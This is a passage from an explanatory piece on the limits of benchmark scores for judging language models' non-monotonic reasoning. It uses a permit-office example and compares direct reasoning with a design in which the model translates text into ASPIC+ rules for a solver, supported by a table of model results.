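Suppose the office wants a language model to decide who gets a permit, and the model has scored 82% on a test of non-monotonic reasoning. The office can't tell from this score whether the model will refuse Ann a permit after someone flags her. With the original door rules, the office can use the dependency graph to infer other results from one test. A language model has no such graph linking its answers to different prompts.

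A score can predict how often the model will be right if the office's questions resemble those in the test. Such scores can be stable. When Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 new samples of their easier problems, no model's accuracy differed significantly between samples.

A model's average score can change with the test conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash completely solved 61.5% of 1,440 problems at low effort and 82.4% of the same problems at high effort. Scores on one test may also fail to predict scores on another. Deveci and colleagues compared twelve combinations of model and setting that all scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning. On the researchers' own benchmark, the same twelve scored between 1.3% and 39.3%.

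The office would learn more by testing the model on its own rules, with the wording and settings it plans to use. It should count failures to revise and needless revisions separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide one of them, as it did for GPT-5.1. The test would also need some cases with long chains of exceptions, where mistakes are more common. Even then, it would cover only the kinds of update somebody thought to include.

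Most of these experiments also state every rule explicitly. In an office, the model might have to work out from emails and a staff handbook that one statement is an exception to another. Deveci and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well the same abilities carry over to ordinary language.

### Letting a solver draw the conclusions

Another option is to have the language model only translate a text into rules and facts, and to have a solver compute what follows from them. Deveci and colleagues describe a related 2026 system, Fang and colleagues' LLM-ASPIC+, in which a language model handles the text and some of the reasoning, and an ASPIC+ component resolves the conflicts.

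One of Deveci and colleagues' twelve tasks measures how well models translate. The model reads a description in English and writes an ASPIC+ theory, which the engine then runs. The translation succeeds if every claim gets the same status as in the original theory. In another task, the model reads a theory and has to determine the status of several claims itself:

| Model and reasoning setting | Writes a correct theory for the engine | Determines every status itself |
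|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 67.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, extra high | 34.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking on | 22.5% | 35.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash translates much more reliably than it computes conclusions, which favours using a solver. The smaller Qwen models do worse at translation. The comparison between translating and computing conclusions is rough because the two tasks use different theories. The translation task is also easier than translating real documents, because its descriptions come from sentence templates and the model is told in advance what status some of the claims should have.

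Once a model has written the rules, an engineer can check whether they are stratified, test a simplified version for strong equivalence, or use s(CASP) to generate a justification. These methods apply only to the rules the model wrote, which may not match the text. Suppose a manager writes that Ann is "on leave pending an inquiry", and the model records "on leave" instead of "suspended". If the permit rule includes the condition "not suspended", the solver finds no record of a suspension and issues a permit. If the rule were only "permit if employee and trained", a missing fact could lead the solver to deny Ann a permit, but not to grant her one.
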